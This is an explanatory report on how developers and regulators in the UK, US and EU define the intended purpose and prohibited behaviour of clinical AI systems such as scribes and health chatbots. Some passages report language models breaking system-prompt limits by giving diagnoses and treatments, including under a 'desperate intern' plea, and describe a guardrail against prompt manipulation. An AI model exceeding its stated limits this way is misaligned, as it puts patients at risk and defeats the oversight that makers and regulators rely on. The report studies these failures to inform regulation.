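# Specifying intended and prohibited behaviour for clinical AI systems before deployment

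## What a clinical AI specification is and what depends on it

Clinical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that uses a model trained on data, rather than rules written by a programmer, to help diagnose, treat or monitor patients or document their care. Before such a system reaches patients, its developer has to state what it is for. The full account, called the scope statement, names the task, patients, users, setting, inputs and outputs, and what the system must not do. Its central part is the intended purpose, which is the use the manufacturer gives for the product in its labelling, instructions and promotion.

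That text determines which laws apply, what the developer has to test and what somebody has to monitor once the product is in use. The UK regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), warns manufacturers in *Crafting an intended purpose in the context of software* (2023) that a poorly defined purpose will hamper their quality systems, clinical evidence and surveillance, and that the agency may treat it as a serious failure in its own right.

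### Kinds of clinical AI

An image classifier assigns a medical picture to a category. DeepX Health's DeepX AI classifies skin lesions to triage patients for skin cancer. It was one of seven products in the second phase of the AI Airlock, a programme in which the regulator and developers work through regulatory problems on real products. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) covers this phase, which ran from April 2025 to March 2026.

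A risk score turns a patient's data into an estimate of something that may happen. The 2023 guidance gives an invented example of software that uses the electronic health record and has one module for deterioration from sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) and another for cardiac arrest. Decision support goes further and suggests a diagnosis or treatment for a clinician to consider. MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), a guide to voice software, describes a product that drafts a report from a doctor's dictation and the patient's test results, then recommends possible diagnoses.

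The ambient scribe TORTUS, another Airlock product, transcribes a consultation, picks out the clinically relevant parts and arranges them into notes and letters for the clinician. A patient-facing chatbot talks to patients directly, with no clinician in between. One example is Nu, an AI health coach from the digital healthcare provider Numan for people on a weight loss programme. Numan presents Nu as a wellness tool.

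Some systems would act without a clinician. The voice guidance describes a hypothetical agent that saves its transcript to the patient's record without review, works out which follow-up tests the patient needs, and orders them.

### Some technical terms

TORTUS and Nu both run on large language models, which generate text. These are a type of foundation model, which its developer trains on very broad data and other companies then adapt to particular jobs. Freyer, Wiest and Gilbert (2025) write in *Policing the Boundary Between Responsible and Irresponsible Placing on the Market* that these models differ from older clinical machine learning mainly in their training data, which is diverse, nonspecific and often far larger.

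A company that builds a scribe on someone else's foundation model steers it largely through a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before any user input. These instructions influence the model's output but do not guarantee it. For an experiment in *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2024) wrote such instructions, telling the model that it was a decision support tool in an outpatient office, that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not authorised it, and that its advice must not replace or direct a professional's judgement.

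Hallucination usually means confident output that is false. In *Hallucinations in medical devices*, FDA scientists Granstedt, Kc and colleagues (2025) define it more tightly, as a plausible error that may be either impactful or benign. Plausibility matters because it makes an error harder to notice. A radiologist who sees streaks across a CT scan knows that the machine produced them. But in one of the paper's examples, an AI model that sharpened a low-resolution scan added two loops of bowel that the patient did not have, and a reader could catch the error only by comparing the result with the full-quality original. Whether an error counts as a hallucination also depends on the intended user, because a patient may believe an answer that a doctor would reject at once.

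Sensitivity and specificity describe how well a classifier performs. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the classifier flags, and specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it clears. The MHRA's 2023 guidance gives the hypothetical example of a classifier that helps trained optometrists identify early diabetic retinopathy (damage to the retina) with at least 97% sensitivity and 88% specificity.

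Suppose that optometrists screen 1,000 people, of whom 100 have the disease. The software detects 97 of them but also flags 108 of the 900 healthy people, so fewer than half of its 205 alarms are correct. In a specialist clinic where 500 in 1,000 people have the disease, 485 of its 545 alarms would be correct, or 89%. An alarm is therefore much more likely to be correct in the clinic, even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same. MHRA tells manufacturers not to assume that these will stay the same, even between two points on the same patient pathway. This is one reason why the scope statement should specify the setting.

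Verification checks that the developer built the system as specified, while validation checks that the system is fit for its stated use. TORTUS illustrates the difference. Its makers tested two safety controls: the Shell, which removes hallucinated content, and the Context Guardrail, which blocks attempts to manipulate the model through crafted text. Both performed as designed in offline tests. In real consultations, the Shell kept working, but the Context Guardrail made no significant difference because users were not trying to manipulate the model. The MHRA grants that the Context Guardrail covered some foreseeable misuse, but only a test under real conditions could show that such misuse was rare in routine clinical work.

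### Qualification: is it a medical device?

Regulators make two decisions about a product. The first, called qualification, is whether it is a medical device. In Great Britain, software qualifies if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, preventing, monitoring or treating disease. Software does not qualify merely because it is used in a hospital or contains a language model.

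The voice guidance works through nine cases. A scribe that summarises a consultation for the clinician to check is not a medical device, but the identical scribe becomes one if its manufacturer claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning and improves patient outcomes". A disclaimer does not stop a product from being a device. In another case, the manufacturer says that its scribe only summarises, yet the product has a button for "generated insights" that suggests diagnoses, with a warning beside it. MHRA counts that product as a device.

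The Royal College of Physicians (RCP) objected that similar technologies could end up under different rules because of how companies market them, rather than how they work in practice. The pair of identical scribes supports this objection. Still, the agency's approach has some merit. A claim gives everyone something fixed to test, and a pure usefulness test would also cover a digitised textbook, which can help a doctor reach a diagnosis. The "insights" case also shows that the agency looks at features as well as claims.

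People's judgements about a product's intended purpose seem to depend on how much of the product they can see. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* reports that participants gave weight to wording and disclaimers when they discussed intended purpose in the abstract, but went mostly by what the product did once they had concrete scenarios. In discussing Nu, one of the test cases, they saw general advice on diet or exercise as wellbeing support, but thought a chatbot that explained a user's own blood results was much more like a medical device. The report records participants' opinions and does not set agency policy.

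### Classification: how risky is it?

If the product is a device, it falls into one of four risk classes, from Class I (lowest) through IIa and IIb to III. Under the British rules most relevant to this software, the default is Class I. A device moves up to IIa if it allows "direct diagnosis", which it does if it provides the diagnosis itself, supplies decisive information for one, or is claimed to be able to do a clinician's diagnostic work. A device that monitors vital signs is in IIb if changes in those signs could mean immediate danger.

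An independent assessor, called an approved body, must certify products in Class IIa and above. Manufacturers of Class I products declare conformity themselves, as Tortus AI currently does for TORTUS. Members of the Airlock's expert committee pointed out that nobody verifies a Class I product's statement of purpose when it enters the market.

For software that writes prose, the line is also hard to find. Telling a user that they appear to have iron deficiency anaemia sounds like a diagnosis. Reporting a low haemoglobin value does not, but it may lead the user to buy the same tablets. The classes are also about to change for some products because the UK is rewriting its device regulations. Summerfield, Ramsay and colleagues, in *UK medical devices reform*, expected the new regulations to be adopted in December 2026 and take effect in June 2027.

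### From risk class to evidence and monitoring

In a diagram in the Airlock report, qualification, classification, clinical evidence and post-market obligations all depend on intended purpose. The MHRA's 2023 guidance illustrates this dependence with an invented case.

A manufacturer makes software that helps general practitioners spot gall bladder cancer on ultrasound. The stated purpose covers adults aged 18 to 70 and excludes people who are pregnant or have had a bowel resection. The manufacturer and its approved body agree on a risk class, but the evidence submitted for assessment does not match the stated purpose. All the ultrasound data came from a single centre of excellence, where specialist radiographers used one type of machine. More than 80% of the patients were women, and their ages ranged from 43 to 79. Nobody had tried the software with general practitioners, its intended users.

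The manufacturer's evidence does not match the stated purpose, though nothing here suggests that the software performs badly. A manufacturer can fix such a mismatch by gathering more evidence or claiming less. This one does both. It runs a study with general practitioners and narrows the age range to 45 to 75. Authorisation comes after a two-year delay. The manufacturer then plans a follow-up study, with the product already on the market, to support an extension to patients aged 18 to 45. Evidence from use can therefore justify a wider purpose later.

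If a manufacturer's statement leaves the patient population open, MHRA assumes the largest population the statement could cover and expects evidence for all of that population. Similarly, a company that sells its sepsis and cardiac arrest scores as one triage product must provide evidence for every module.

Once the product is on sale, the manufacturer must carry out post-market surveillance, which means collecting evidence about the device in use and acting on it. The purpose statement makes that evidence interpretable. For example, if a scribe's note contains a diagnosis that nobody in the room mentioned, staff can recognise this as a departure from scope only if somebody has written down that the scribe records only what people said.

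Britain's device regulations impose no post-market surveillance duties on a product that does not qualify as a device, whatever its effect on care. Part of the RCP's complaint about scribes was that the burden would therefore rest on individual clinicians and hospital trusts instead of being shared within a regulated framework.

### Why language models strain the chain

All of this presumes that a product does roughly what its maker says it does. MHRA acknowledges that its guidance on intended purpose largely assumes a "static, well-bounded, and functionally deterministic system". The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which advises the agency, similarly found in September 2026 that existing regulatory approaches suit products that are "easier to reliably assess at a single point in time", as quoted in HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations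 for shared responsibility*. *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the government accepted all 44 of the Commission's recommendations in October 2026.

A retinopathy classifier can misread a retina but cannot recommend an antibiotic, whereas a scribe built on a language model can, because the model can produce almost any text. The scribe's maker therefore cannot prevent it from diagnosing just by leaving out a diagnostic feature, and has to restrict an ability that came with the model.

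The Airlock found signs of possible out-of-scope output in about 39% of real-world TORTUS notes without active guardrails, the technical controls meant to keep a system within scope. With guardrails on, the figure was 20%. The Shell presumably accounts for most of the drop, since the Context Guardrail performed poorly in real use. Even 20% is high for a product whose stated purpose is documentation, though these figures count flagged notes from a single product, not confirmed diagnoses or injuries to patients.

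Written instructions alone did worse in the experiment by Weissman and colleagues. They gave the May 2024 versions of GPT-4 and Llama 3 the instructions described earlier, then presented each of five emergencies, including a cardiac arrest and an opioid overdose, five times. Every GPT-4 response and 52% of Llama 3's broke the instructions by offering a specific diagnosis or treatment. These prompts did not try to trick the models, and the rates were lower, at 80% and 36%, when the researchers added a plea from a "desperate intern". All the final answers on routine preventive care followed the instructions.

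Both models are long out of date, so the percentages are of historical interest. The paper also judged all the suggestions clinically appropriate, a finding of more lasting relevance because it means an answer can be good medicine and still be out of scope. That judgement looks generous, since the paper's table lists aspirin as Llama 3's advice for anaphylaxis and for opioid overdose, and aspirin treats neither.

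MHRA holds that unintended outputs and user misuse "do not inherently introduce new intended purposes", though it expects manufacturers to design products that behave consistently with their stated purpose. A scribe that occasionally produces a diagnosis can therefore remain a documentation tool for regulatory purposes. Its behaviour can also change without any decision by its manufacturer. Airlock participants noted that when a third party supplies the foundation model, shifts in function can be hard to trace to any particular change.

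*Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* observes that the public increasingly uses general-purpose chatbots for clinical decisions, against the chatbots' terms of use. ECRI, a US patient-safety non-profit, ranked misuse of AI chatbots first among its health technology hazards for 2026, according to EMARKETER's *Watchdog raises concerns over consumer use of health AI chatbots*. Martin and Peile (2026), in *AI in Medicine*, argue that one such product, ChatGPT Health, is already an unregulated medical device because its intended use includes diagnosis from symptoms.

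European device law expects a provider to define, estimate and reduce the risks of its product. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* argues that the general capabilities of language models conflict with this approach to risk management, even after a provider has tuned a model to one medical task. The developer of a retinopathy classifier can start from a short list of possible outputs and ask what harm each might do. The developer of a scribe has no such list, so they have to specify prohibited behaviour, meaning what the system must not do whatever the user asks, in far more detail.

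## Intended purpose in US, UK and EU law

In US, UK and EU law, whether software is a medical device depends on what its manufacturer intends it for, but regulators differ in the evidence they use to establish that intention. UK and EU regulators look mainly at documents the manufacturer writes. US regulators can also look at how the product works, who buys it and what buyers do with it.

### The definitions

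US law uses the term "intended use", which the current rule, section 801.4 of the federal labelling regulations (eCFR, *Meaning of intended uses*, 2021), defines as the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for a product's labelling. Regulators and courts infer this intent from evidence and need not take the firm's word for it. The evidence may include the firm's statements, the product's design or composition, or the circumstances of its distribution.

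The phrase about design and composition dates from 2021. FDA had been trying to revise the rule since 2015, as it recounts in the Federal Register (2021). It published a version in January 2017, delayed it after a petition for reconsideration, and brought a replacement into force on 1 September 2021. *Five Ways FDA's New Final Rule on Intended Use* (2021), by the law firm Sidley, quotes FDA's reply to commenters who objected to the new phrase. FDA said that design includes a product's characteristics, which it had long treated as relevant. In software, these characteristics could presumably include a button or a type of output.

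The 2021 amendment also dealt with off-label use, meaning use for a purpose or population outside the stated one. The old rule required a manufacturer to supply new labelling once it knew that customers were using a device for something else. FDA deleted this requirement and added that a firm's knowledge that health care providers prescribe or use its device for a new purpose does not alone establish that the firm intends that use.

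The limit protects only devices that FDA has authorised or exempted from premarket notification. A general-purpose chatbot is normally neither, and many of the people who ask it about their symptoms are not health care providers, so its developer could not rely on the limit. That does not make the chatbot a device, because knowledge of how people use a product is only one of several kinds of evidence of intended use, and the rule does not specify how much weight it carries.

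The UK Medical Devices Regulations 2002 define intended purpose more narrowly. For all devices except active implants such as pacemakers, it depends only on the labelling, instructions and promotional materials. The MHRA counts websites, sales presentations and online advertisements as promotional materials.

Article 2(12) of the EU Medical Device Regulation also includes sales statements and the purpose the manufacturer specified in its clinical evaluation, the documented assessment of the device's clinical evidence. If a company advertises one purpose and studies another, the device's intended purpose is therefore contradictory. The EU regulation also applies in Northern Ireland, so an AI scribe sold in both Belfast and Glasgow has to satisfy two definitions.

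Article 3(12) of the EU AI Act also defines intended purpose, but it covers AI systems of every kind and uses the term "provider" instead of "manufacturer". Its definition includes the specific context and conditions of use, and it adds technical documentation to the evidence of intended purpose. The addition of technical documentation may be more useful to regulators, because they can compare what a company tells customers with what its engineers wrote down.

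| Law | Term | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| US, 21 CFR 801.4 | Intended use | The firm's statements, product design or composition, circumstances of distribution |
| UK Medical Devices Regulations 2002 | Intended purpose | Labelling, instructions, promotional materials |
| EU Medical Device Regulation, Article 2(12) | Intended purpose | Label, instructions, promotional and sales materials or statements, clinical evaluation |
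| EU AI Act, Article 3(12) | Intended purpose | Instructions, promotional and sales materials, statements, technical documentation |

US regulators also use the term "indications for use", which covers the disease or condition a device is for and the patients it is meant for. Suppose a company intends its software to detect eye disease in photographs of the retina. FDA might clear it for detecting diabetic retinopathy in adults who have diabetes and have not previously been diagnosed with retinopathy. Using the software on a child's photographs would serve the same general purpose but fall outside the indications. FDA treats a use that is missing from a cleared device's indications statement as unapproved.

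Someone other than the maker can also give a product a new purpose. Under the US rule, a distributor that sells an article for a different use must supply labelling for that use. The AI Act goes further and places the provider's duties on anyone who changes the intended purpose of an AI system, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk. A hospital that turned a general chatbot into a diagnostic tool could take on those duties.

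### Dates in the EU and the UK

The AI Act treats a medical device as high-risk if EU device law requires an outside body to assess it and the device either is an AI system or contains AI as a safety component. This covers most diagnostic software, because the EU puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in Class IIa or above, and those classes require outside assessment. High-risk devices must meet requirements for risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight.

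As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 August 2028 at the latest. In December it separately proposed changing device law so that most of the high-risk duties would not apply directly to medical devices. A manufacturer should check the consolidated text before planning around the 2027 date.

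In Britain, the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. The government accepted them on 6 October in MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026), but this did not itself amend the 2002 definition.

### The US exclusion for decision support

In 2016 Congress took some clinical decision support out of the legal definition of a device. The 21st Century Cures Act sets four criteria, and a software function has to meet all of them:

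1. Its maker does not intend it to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test instrument, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. Its maker intends it to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's symptoms and results or a clinical guideline.
3. Its maker intends it to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
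4. Its maker intends the professional to be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, and so not to rely primarily on the software.

FDA explains how it interprets these criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document that binds neither the agency nor the public. Criterion 1 excludes all image classifiers, as well as software that analyses a stream of measurements. FDA treats a single laboratory blood glucose result as medical information, but readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern. It counts even five successive heartbeat intervals as a pattern if they come from a wearable heart monitor.

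Under criterion 3, software that recommends treatments is a device if it is intended for patients, but may fall outside regulation if it is intended for doctors.

Criterion 4 is the hardest for a developer to meet. FDA recommends a plain-language account of the method, the data behind it and the validation results, along with any information missing for the patient in question. Two of FDA's examples differ mainly in the information they provide about the underlying studies. One product, which is not a device, ranks cancer drugs for a doctor, supplies the full reports of the clinical studies it used, and identifies the studies that best match the patient. The other ranks depression treatments in much the same way but is a device because it does not supply the full reports or identify the closest matches.

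This test is hard to apply to a language model because the model can write a persuasive rationale for almost any recommendation, and nothing guarantees that the rationale reflects how it reached the answer. FDA's guidance mentions AI only in a list of methods that a developer might describe.

Software for urgent decisions fails criterion 4 whatever it discloses, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to check its recommendations. FDA also cites automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a machine's suggestions, which grows under time pressure. The cardiac arrest and opioid overdose scenarios that Weissman and colleagues tested models on both involve urgent decisions of this kind.

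### What changed in January 2026

The FDA's 2022 guidance had treated software as a device if it gave a doctor one specific answer instead of a list of options. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, thought the agency was imposing conditions that Congress had not written.

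On 6 January 2026, FDA partly relaxed its position. It does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the criteria. Lawyers call this enforcement discretion. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that such a product still fails criterion 3. FDA has chosen not to regulate it and could reverse that decision.

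One of FDA's examples is a function that predicts a patient's future risk of heart attack or a similar event from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. It may go to market without review. FDA will regulate the same function if it predicts an event within the next 24 hours or also uses genetic data with no established relevance. Gonzalez and Newberger note that it is unclear where the cutoff lies between 24 hours and the indefinite future. The National Law Review adds that FDA does not explain how it will judge whether a recommendation was the only appropriate one.

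The agency also removed a sentence under which software failed criterion 3 if it reported that a patient "may exhibit signs" of a disease. A correction on 29 January revised the remaining references to urgency in the discussion of criterion 3, but several worked examples still list urgent software as failing "Criterion 3 or 4".

FDA made these changes without asking for public comment. Gonzalez and Newberger think the agency had sometimes been too cautious about low-risk software, but they ask whether it has now put innovation ahead of patient safety, because an unvalidated risk score can do harm. The developer's statement of purpose matters more for products in this group, since no FDA reviewer will read it before patients are exposed to the results.

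A second guidance, issued the same day, covers wellness products. Software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease is not a device under the Cures Act. In 2025 FDA had told the wearables company WHOOP that its blood pressure feature could not qualify, because such a feature is inherently associated with diagnosing high or low blood pressure. Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) describes the new policy as a departure from that position.

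FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) now allows a non-invasive product to estimate blood pressure, blood glucose or oxygen saturation if its maker intends the figures solely for wellness. The product must not replace an authorised device or prompt any specific clinical action. It may suggest that the user see a professional when a reading is out of range, but it may not name a disease or call the reading abnormal. Gonzalez and Newberger expect this to confuse people, who will learn that they should see a doctor but not why. They also find the policy inconsistent because it allows validated clinical values in one place and forbids clinical thresholds in another.

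A reference to a specific disease takes a product out of the policy, whether the reference appears in the labelling, advertising, user interface or functionality. A wellness chatbot whose marketing complies with the policy could therefore still fall outside it because of what the chatbot tells users.

### When a scribe becomes a device in Britain

The British counterpart for voice software is MHRA's *Guidance on Ambient Voice Technology-Enabled Products* (2026), the source of the nine cases described earlier. In five of the nine, the product is not a device, and in all five it adds no clinical information of its own. It may transcribe or summarise a consultation, sort what people said into lists of problems and medicines, or draft a discharge letter from the patient's record, provided that a clinician reviews the result.

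The distinction is narrow in clinical coding, where hospitals record diagnoses as standard codes. If a doctor mentions type 2 diabetes, a scribe can offer the matching code and remain an administrative tool. If the patient only describes thirst and frequent urination, a scribe that offers the same code has deduced a diagnosis, which the exempt product must not do.

An AI scribe that estimates the probability of a disease, for clinicians to rely on when choosing treatment, is a Class IIa device. The MHRA ranks warnings as the weakest form of risk reduction and expects manufacturers to remove the risk through design first. It also tells them to reassess a product's regulatory status with every change, because a new feature can turn an administrative tool into a device.

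Tortus AI explains in its chapter of MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026) that it registered the TORTUS scribe as a Class I device based on the existing framework and NHS England's advice on scribes. But by the reasoning of the voice guidance, a scribe that only documents a consultation would not be a device. A company that registers anyway takes on surveillance duties that a competitor with an identical product can avoid.

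### Should words or function decide?

One reason to rely on the maker's words is that a developer can then work out which rules will apply before building anything. Another is that claims affect how people use a product. A doctor who has heard that a summary "guides diagnosis" may rely on it more than a doctor who regards it as a record. It is reasonable to require the company that encouraged this reliance to produce evidence that it is justified.

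Commenters on the US rule wanted FDA to determine intended use only from promotional claims made in the marketplace. FDA refused. Its reply in the Federal Register repeats a remark by four Supreme Court justices, dissenting in a 2000 tobacco case, that the statute contains the word "intended", not "claimed". The majority in that case left the question open, so the remark is not binding law, but lower courts have repeatedly looked beyond the label. One court treated synthetic drugs as drugs even though the sellers had labelled them as potpourri or incense, "not for human consumption". In another case, people sold unlabelled balloons of nitrous oxide in the car park of a rock concert, and the judge thought that buyers could learn everything they needed to know from the setting.

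Claims alone can still bring even a harmless product under regulation. A court once held that honey was a drug because its seller promoted it as a cure for various diseases, and the British scribe likewise became a device through its advertising. But a potent product is not automatically exempt from regulation because its seller makes no claims about it.

These precedents fit language models imperfectly. The potpourri sellers knew what their customers wanted, whereas the maker of an AI scribe may intend it only to write accurate notes and still sell a product that sometimes diagnoses. The case for looking at function therefore rests here on risk rather than on the maker's intent. A disclaimer tells users how the product is meant to be used but does not control the model's output, and a clinician who acts on a stray diagnosis faces the same risk of error whether or not anyone meant the software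 to produce it.

A test of function would cover far too much, though, if function meant everything a product can do. Every tool built on a general-purpose model would then be a diagnostic device, including one that writes appointment letters. The test works only if it covers only what the maker built, promoted or knowingly left in place.

MHRA comes close to this. It looks at features, but also asks manufacturers to consider what a reasonable user would expect from the product's design and presentation. The Airlock case study report makes a similar division. It treats hallucinations and unsupported inferences as risks for the manufacturer to control and monitor, while clinical prioritisation or decision support that the manufacturer deliberately designed may extend the intended purpose and raise the risk class.

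That division is sound for occasional errors but weaker for a fault that the manufacturer has measured and continues to ship, because "unintended" then begins to mean only "unwanted". American law can take this into account, since what a firm knows about the use of its product can be evidence of intent. The British definition does not mention knowledge, so the fault has to be handled through risk management instead. Neither regulator has set a rate at which stray diagnoses amount to a new purpose. Tortus AI, which measured such output in its own product, suggests that thresholds would help but does not propose a figure for reclassification.

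### The February 2026 workshop

The Airlock workshop mentioned earlier put the question to a room of regulators, clinicians, developers, academics and patient representatives on 5 February 2026.

MHRA reports that participants thought certain verbs in a purpose statement tended to imply a medical purpose, including obvious ones such as "diagnose" and "prescribe" but also "assess", "estimate" and "reduce". Words such as "disorder" and "syndrome" had the same effect, as did any promise to inform users about changes in dose. A product's name could also imply a medical purpose, and participants advised against calling a non-clinical tool a "Clinical Companion". They did not think single words could determine whether a purpose was medical. For example, advice to walk 10,000 steps a day is ordinary lifestyle advice, but they felt it could become medical advice when the person receiving it takes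 medication for obesity.

They also counted "You have this disease" as medical advice, but not "You may have this disease". Developers should be wary of relying on this distinction. Under existing MHRA guidance, an indicative diagnosis may be enough to count as direct diagnosis when the user is a layperson, and a hedged statement to a worried patient is very much like an indicative diagnosis. The distinction would also be easy to exploit, since developers can use a system prompt to add "may" to every answer without changing what the user does next.

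Numan presented four versions of its health coach, Nu. The first gave general lifestyle advice and used no personal data. The second drew on diet, sleep, activity and weight. The third added blood test results that a clinician had reviewed, and the fourth combined those results with a memory of earlier conversations and the user's history over time.

Numan reports that personalisation alone did not make Nu look medical to participants. Personalisation mattered much more when Nu tailored its advice to a person's blood results, and adding memory made participants worry that a series of chats was becoming monitoring. Features that had seemed harmless in a lifestyle coach raised concerns when combined, although participants were already uneasy about Nu explaining an individual's blood results before memory was introduced.

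In their view, a report of low iron becomes more medical if Nu also recommends supplements, and more so if it tracks the level from month to month. There was also a safety concern, because some conditions change what counts as a normal result, and an AI coach that does not know about the condition could give confident, personal and wrong advice. The patient representative still argued strongly for the richer version, saying that context makes such a tool useful.

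After turning from wording to function, participants agreed that readers learn more from a purpose statement's examples of the product's output than from its choice of words. Developers can act on this by including sample outputs in the scope statement.

The evidence is limited, however, because it comes from one discussion of mostly hypothetical features, and a technical fault prevented Numan from demonstrating its prototype. The exercises also followed a morning of debate about wording, which may have changed some participants' views. Participants did not find a threshold at which explaining a blood test becomes medical interpretation, and they ran out of time before discussing Aegis, the classifier that checks Nu's messages. Numan had wanted to know whether building Aegis into the live conversation as a safety measure would affect Nu's regulatory status.

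One proposal was for manufacturers near the boundary to publish a "Disqualification Statement" explaining why their product is not a medical device and how they prevent it from gradually taking on medical functions. The products would fall outside MHRA's device rules, so MHRA would not enforce the statements, and a company could ignore its own without breaking those rules. The statements would be useful in practice to hospitals and other buyers, who could test products against them or write them into contracts.

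## What a scope statement should contain

A hospital can check a product against its scope statement only if the statement makes claims that a test could prove wrong. The MHRA similarly tells manufacturers that a purpose statement is probably unsuitable if nobody could assemble clinical evidence that the device performs as claimed.

Four documents list what a scope statement should include. MHRA's 2023 guidance lists four elements: the device's structure and function, its patients, its users, and the environment of use. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), through which national regulators develop common approaches, lists seven in *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025). That document separates the disease from the medical purpose, makes contraindications their own element, and provides a fill-in-the-blank template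 sentence.

FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) is draft guidance on what companies should submit for review and put in their labelling. In October 2026, FDA made finishing it a priority for the following 12 months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Article 13 of the EU AI Act, the only one of the four texts that is itself law, lists what the provider of a high-risk system must tell the organisations that deploy it.

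All four cover purpose, users and outputs in some form. They differ more on the following points.

| Element | MHRA | IMDRF | FDA draft | AI Act, Article 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusions | Patients, users, environments and other restrictions | A separate element | Contraindications and warnings, plus lesser limitations | Circumstances that may create risks, including foreseeable misuse |
| Input limits | Inputs, compatible hardware and software | Inputs and their source | Compatible devices, acquisition protocols, effect of missing inputs | Input specifications, where appropriate |
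| Subgroup performance | Evidence for the whole population, with any division into subgroups explained in the technical file | Not among the seven elements | Results by patient group, site and equipment | Results for specific groups, where appropriate |
| Version | Review of the statement as the product changes | How the software changes, in a separate description | A new device identifier for a new version | Changes the provider planned in advance |

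The MHRA, FDA and IMDRF guidance also differs on length. MHRA wants a short, clear statement with the supporting detail in other documents, whereas FDA's labelling list would fill several pages. IMDRF attaches a longer description to a brief statement of purpose. This seems best, because a nurse can read the short part and a tester can work from the long one.

### Purpose, patients and users

The statement should name the medical purpose and the condition, including the condition's stage and severity. MHRA's example of a vague statement is that the invented retinopathy classifier described earlier is for "monitoring disease progression in patients with diabetes". In MHRA's improved version, the classifier helps to identify stage 1 retinopathy. These purposes call for different studies, so a developer who leaves the purpose vague can easily run the wrong one. To show that software can monitor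 progression, a developer needs images of the same eyes over time, while a single examination of each patient may be enough to test detection.

"Patients with diabetes" is also too broad. It includes a nine-year-old with type 1 diabetes, but the classifier was trained only on data from people aged 40 to 70 with type 2. MHRA's version limits the product to that group, and the agency would list type 1 diabetes as a contraindication. MHRA's *Writing an intended purpose statement for software medical devices* interprets every other element of the statement as broadly as it does the patient population.

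The statement should give users' roles, qualifications and training. MHRA considers a statement vague if it lists several kinds of user without explaining how their use differs. FDA defines users more broadly than most developers would, including the people who install and maintain the software and the administrators who decide how to deploy it. Patients count as users if they operate the device, interpret its output or make decisions based on it, and they need instructions at a suitable reading level.

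IMDRF asks whether the software lets people perform a task they could not otherwise perform. This matters because such users are often the least able to notice a wrong answer. If the scope statement does not specify the user, a developer may test the software with experts and sell it to novices, as the maker of the gall bladder software planned to do.

### Setting, inputs and outputs

IMDRF treats two otherwise identical products as different devices if their makers intend them for different settings. The setting covers where the product is used, the computer systems around the software, and the point in the patient's care when the output arrives.

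A scope statement should specify when in the clinical workflow the software is used, because timing can change the consequences of an error. Suppose the software misses a cancer on a scan. If a radiologist reads the scan first and uses the software as a second check, the radiologist may still have found the cancer. If the software decides which scans a radiologist reads at all, the patient may go home undiagnosed. A statement that the product "supports cancer detection" covers both arrangements, so a hospital could switch from one to the other without noticing that it had left the tested use. The FDA asks developers to describe what circumstances lead to use, how clinicians will use the output, and how much the device automates compared with current care.

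The scope statement should describe inputs in similar detail. In its draft, FDA asks for a list of compatible equipment, the steps users must take to prepare the data, and the effect of a missing input. In one of its examples, the manufacturer may have trained its model on sex at birth, while the hospital's "sex" field records self-reported sex. The software would accept either without an error message, so nothing would alert users to the mismatch.

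A product built on a language model may accept anything a person can type. The developer should at least state the input languages, the maximum input length, and whether users may add photographs or documents.

IMDRF divides outputs into clinical interpretations (such as a diagnosis or a dose), workflow recommendations (such as which scan to order), and data for medical use (such as the volume of an organ). The statement should also specify what the user is supposed to do with the output. MHRA treats leaving this out as a form of vagueness. The omission is serious because a risk score of 0.7 could lead one doctor to order a test and another to do nothing.

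Some products let a hospital choose the threshold at which the software raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more disease and produces more false alarms, so two hospitals using the same product at different thresholds could in effect be running different tests. FDA wants the labelling to report performance at each available setting and explain how users can tell which setting is active.

### Exclusions, limits and version

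The MHRA uses "contraindication" more broadly than doctors do, to cover unsuitable users and environments as well as patients. A developer therefore has to list the groups it has not studied, which is commercially awkward but much cheaper than studying them all. Each kind of exclusion and prohibition needs separate treatment.

Known limitations are facts that should lower a user's confidence without ruling out use. In the FDA's example, the training data contained only a few patients with a rare form of a disease. That may not justify a formal warning, but a doctor would want to know about it when the model suggests that form as the diagnosis.

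An average can hide a limitation of this kind. Suppose a developer tests a chatbot on 400 messages that describe warning symptoms, and it gives the right advice for 392 of them, or 98%. Eighty of the messages came from people who speak English as a second language, and these messages accounted for six of the eight errors. The chatbot was right 92.5% of the time for this group and 99.4% for everyone else, so its error rate was 12 times as high for the second-language speakers. Because the group sent only 80 messages, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 85% to 97%. FDA's draft is clearly better than MHRA's model statement on this element. It asks for confidence intervals with every performance estimate, and for results by equipment and location as well as by age, sex, race and ethnicity. MHRA's statement, for the retinopathy classifier, gives only one overall pair of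 figures.

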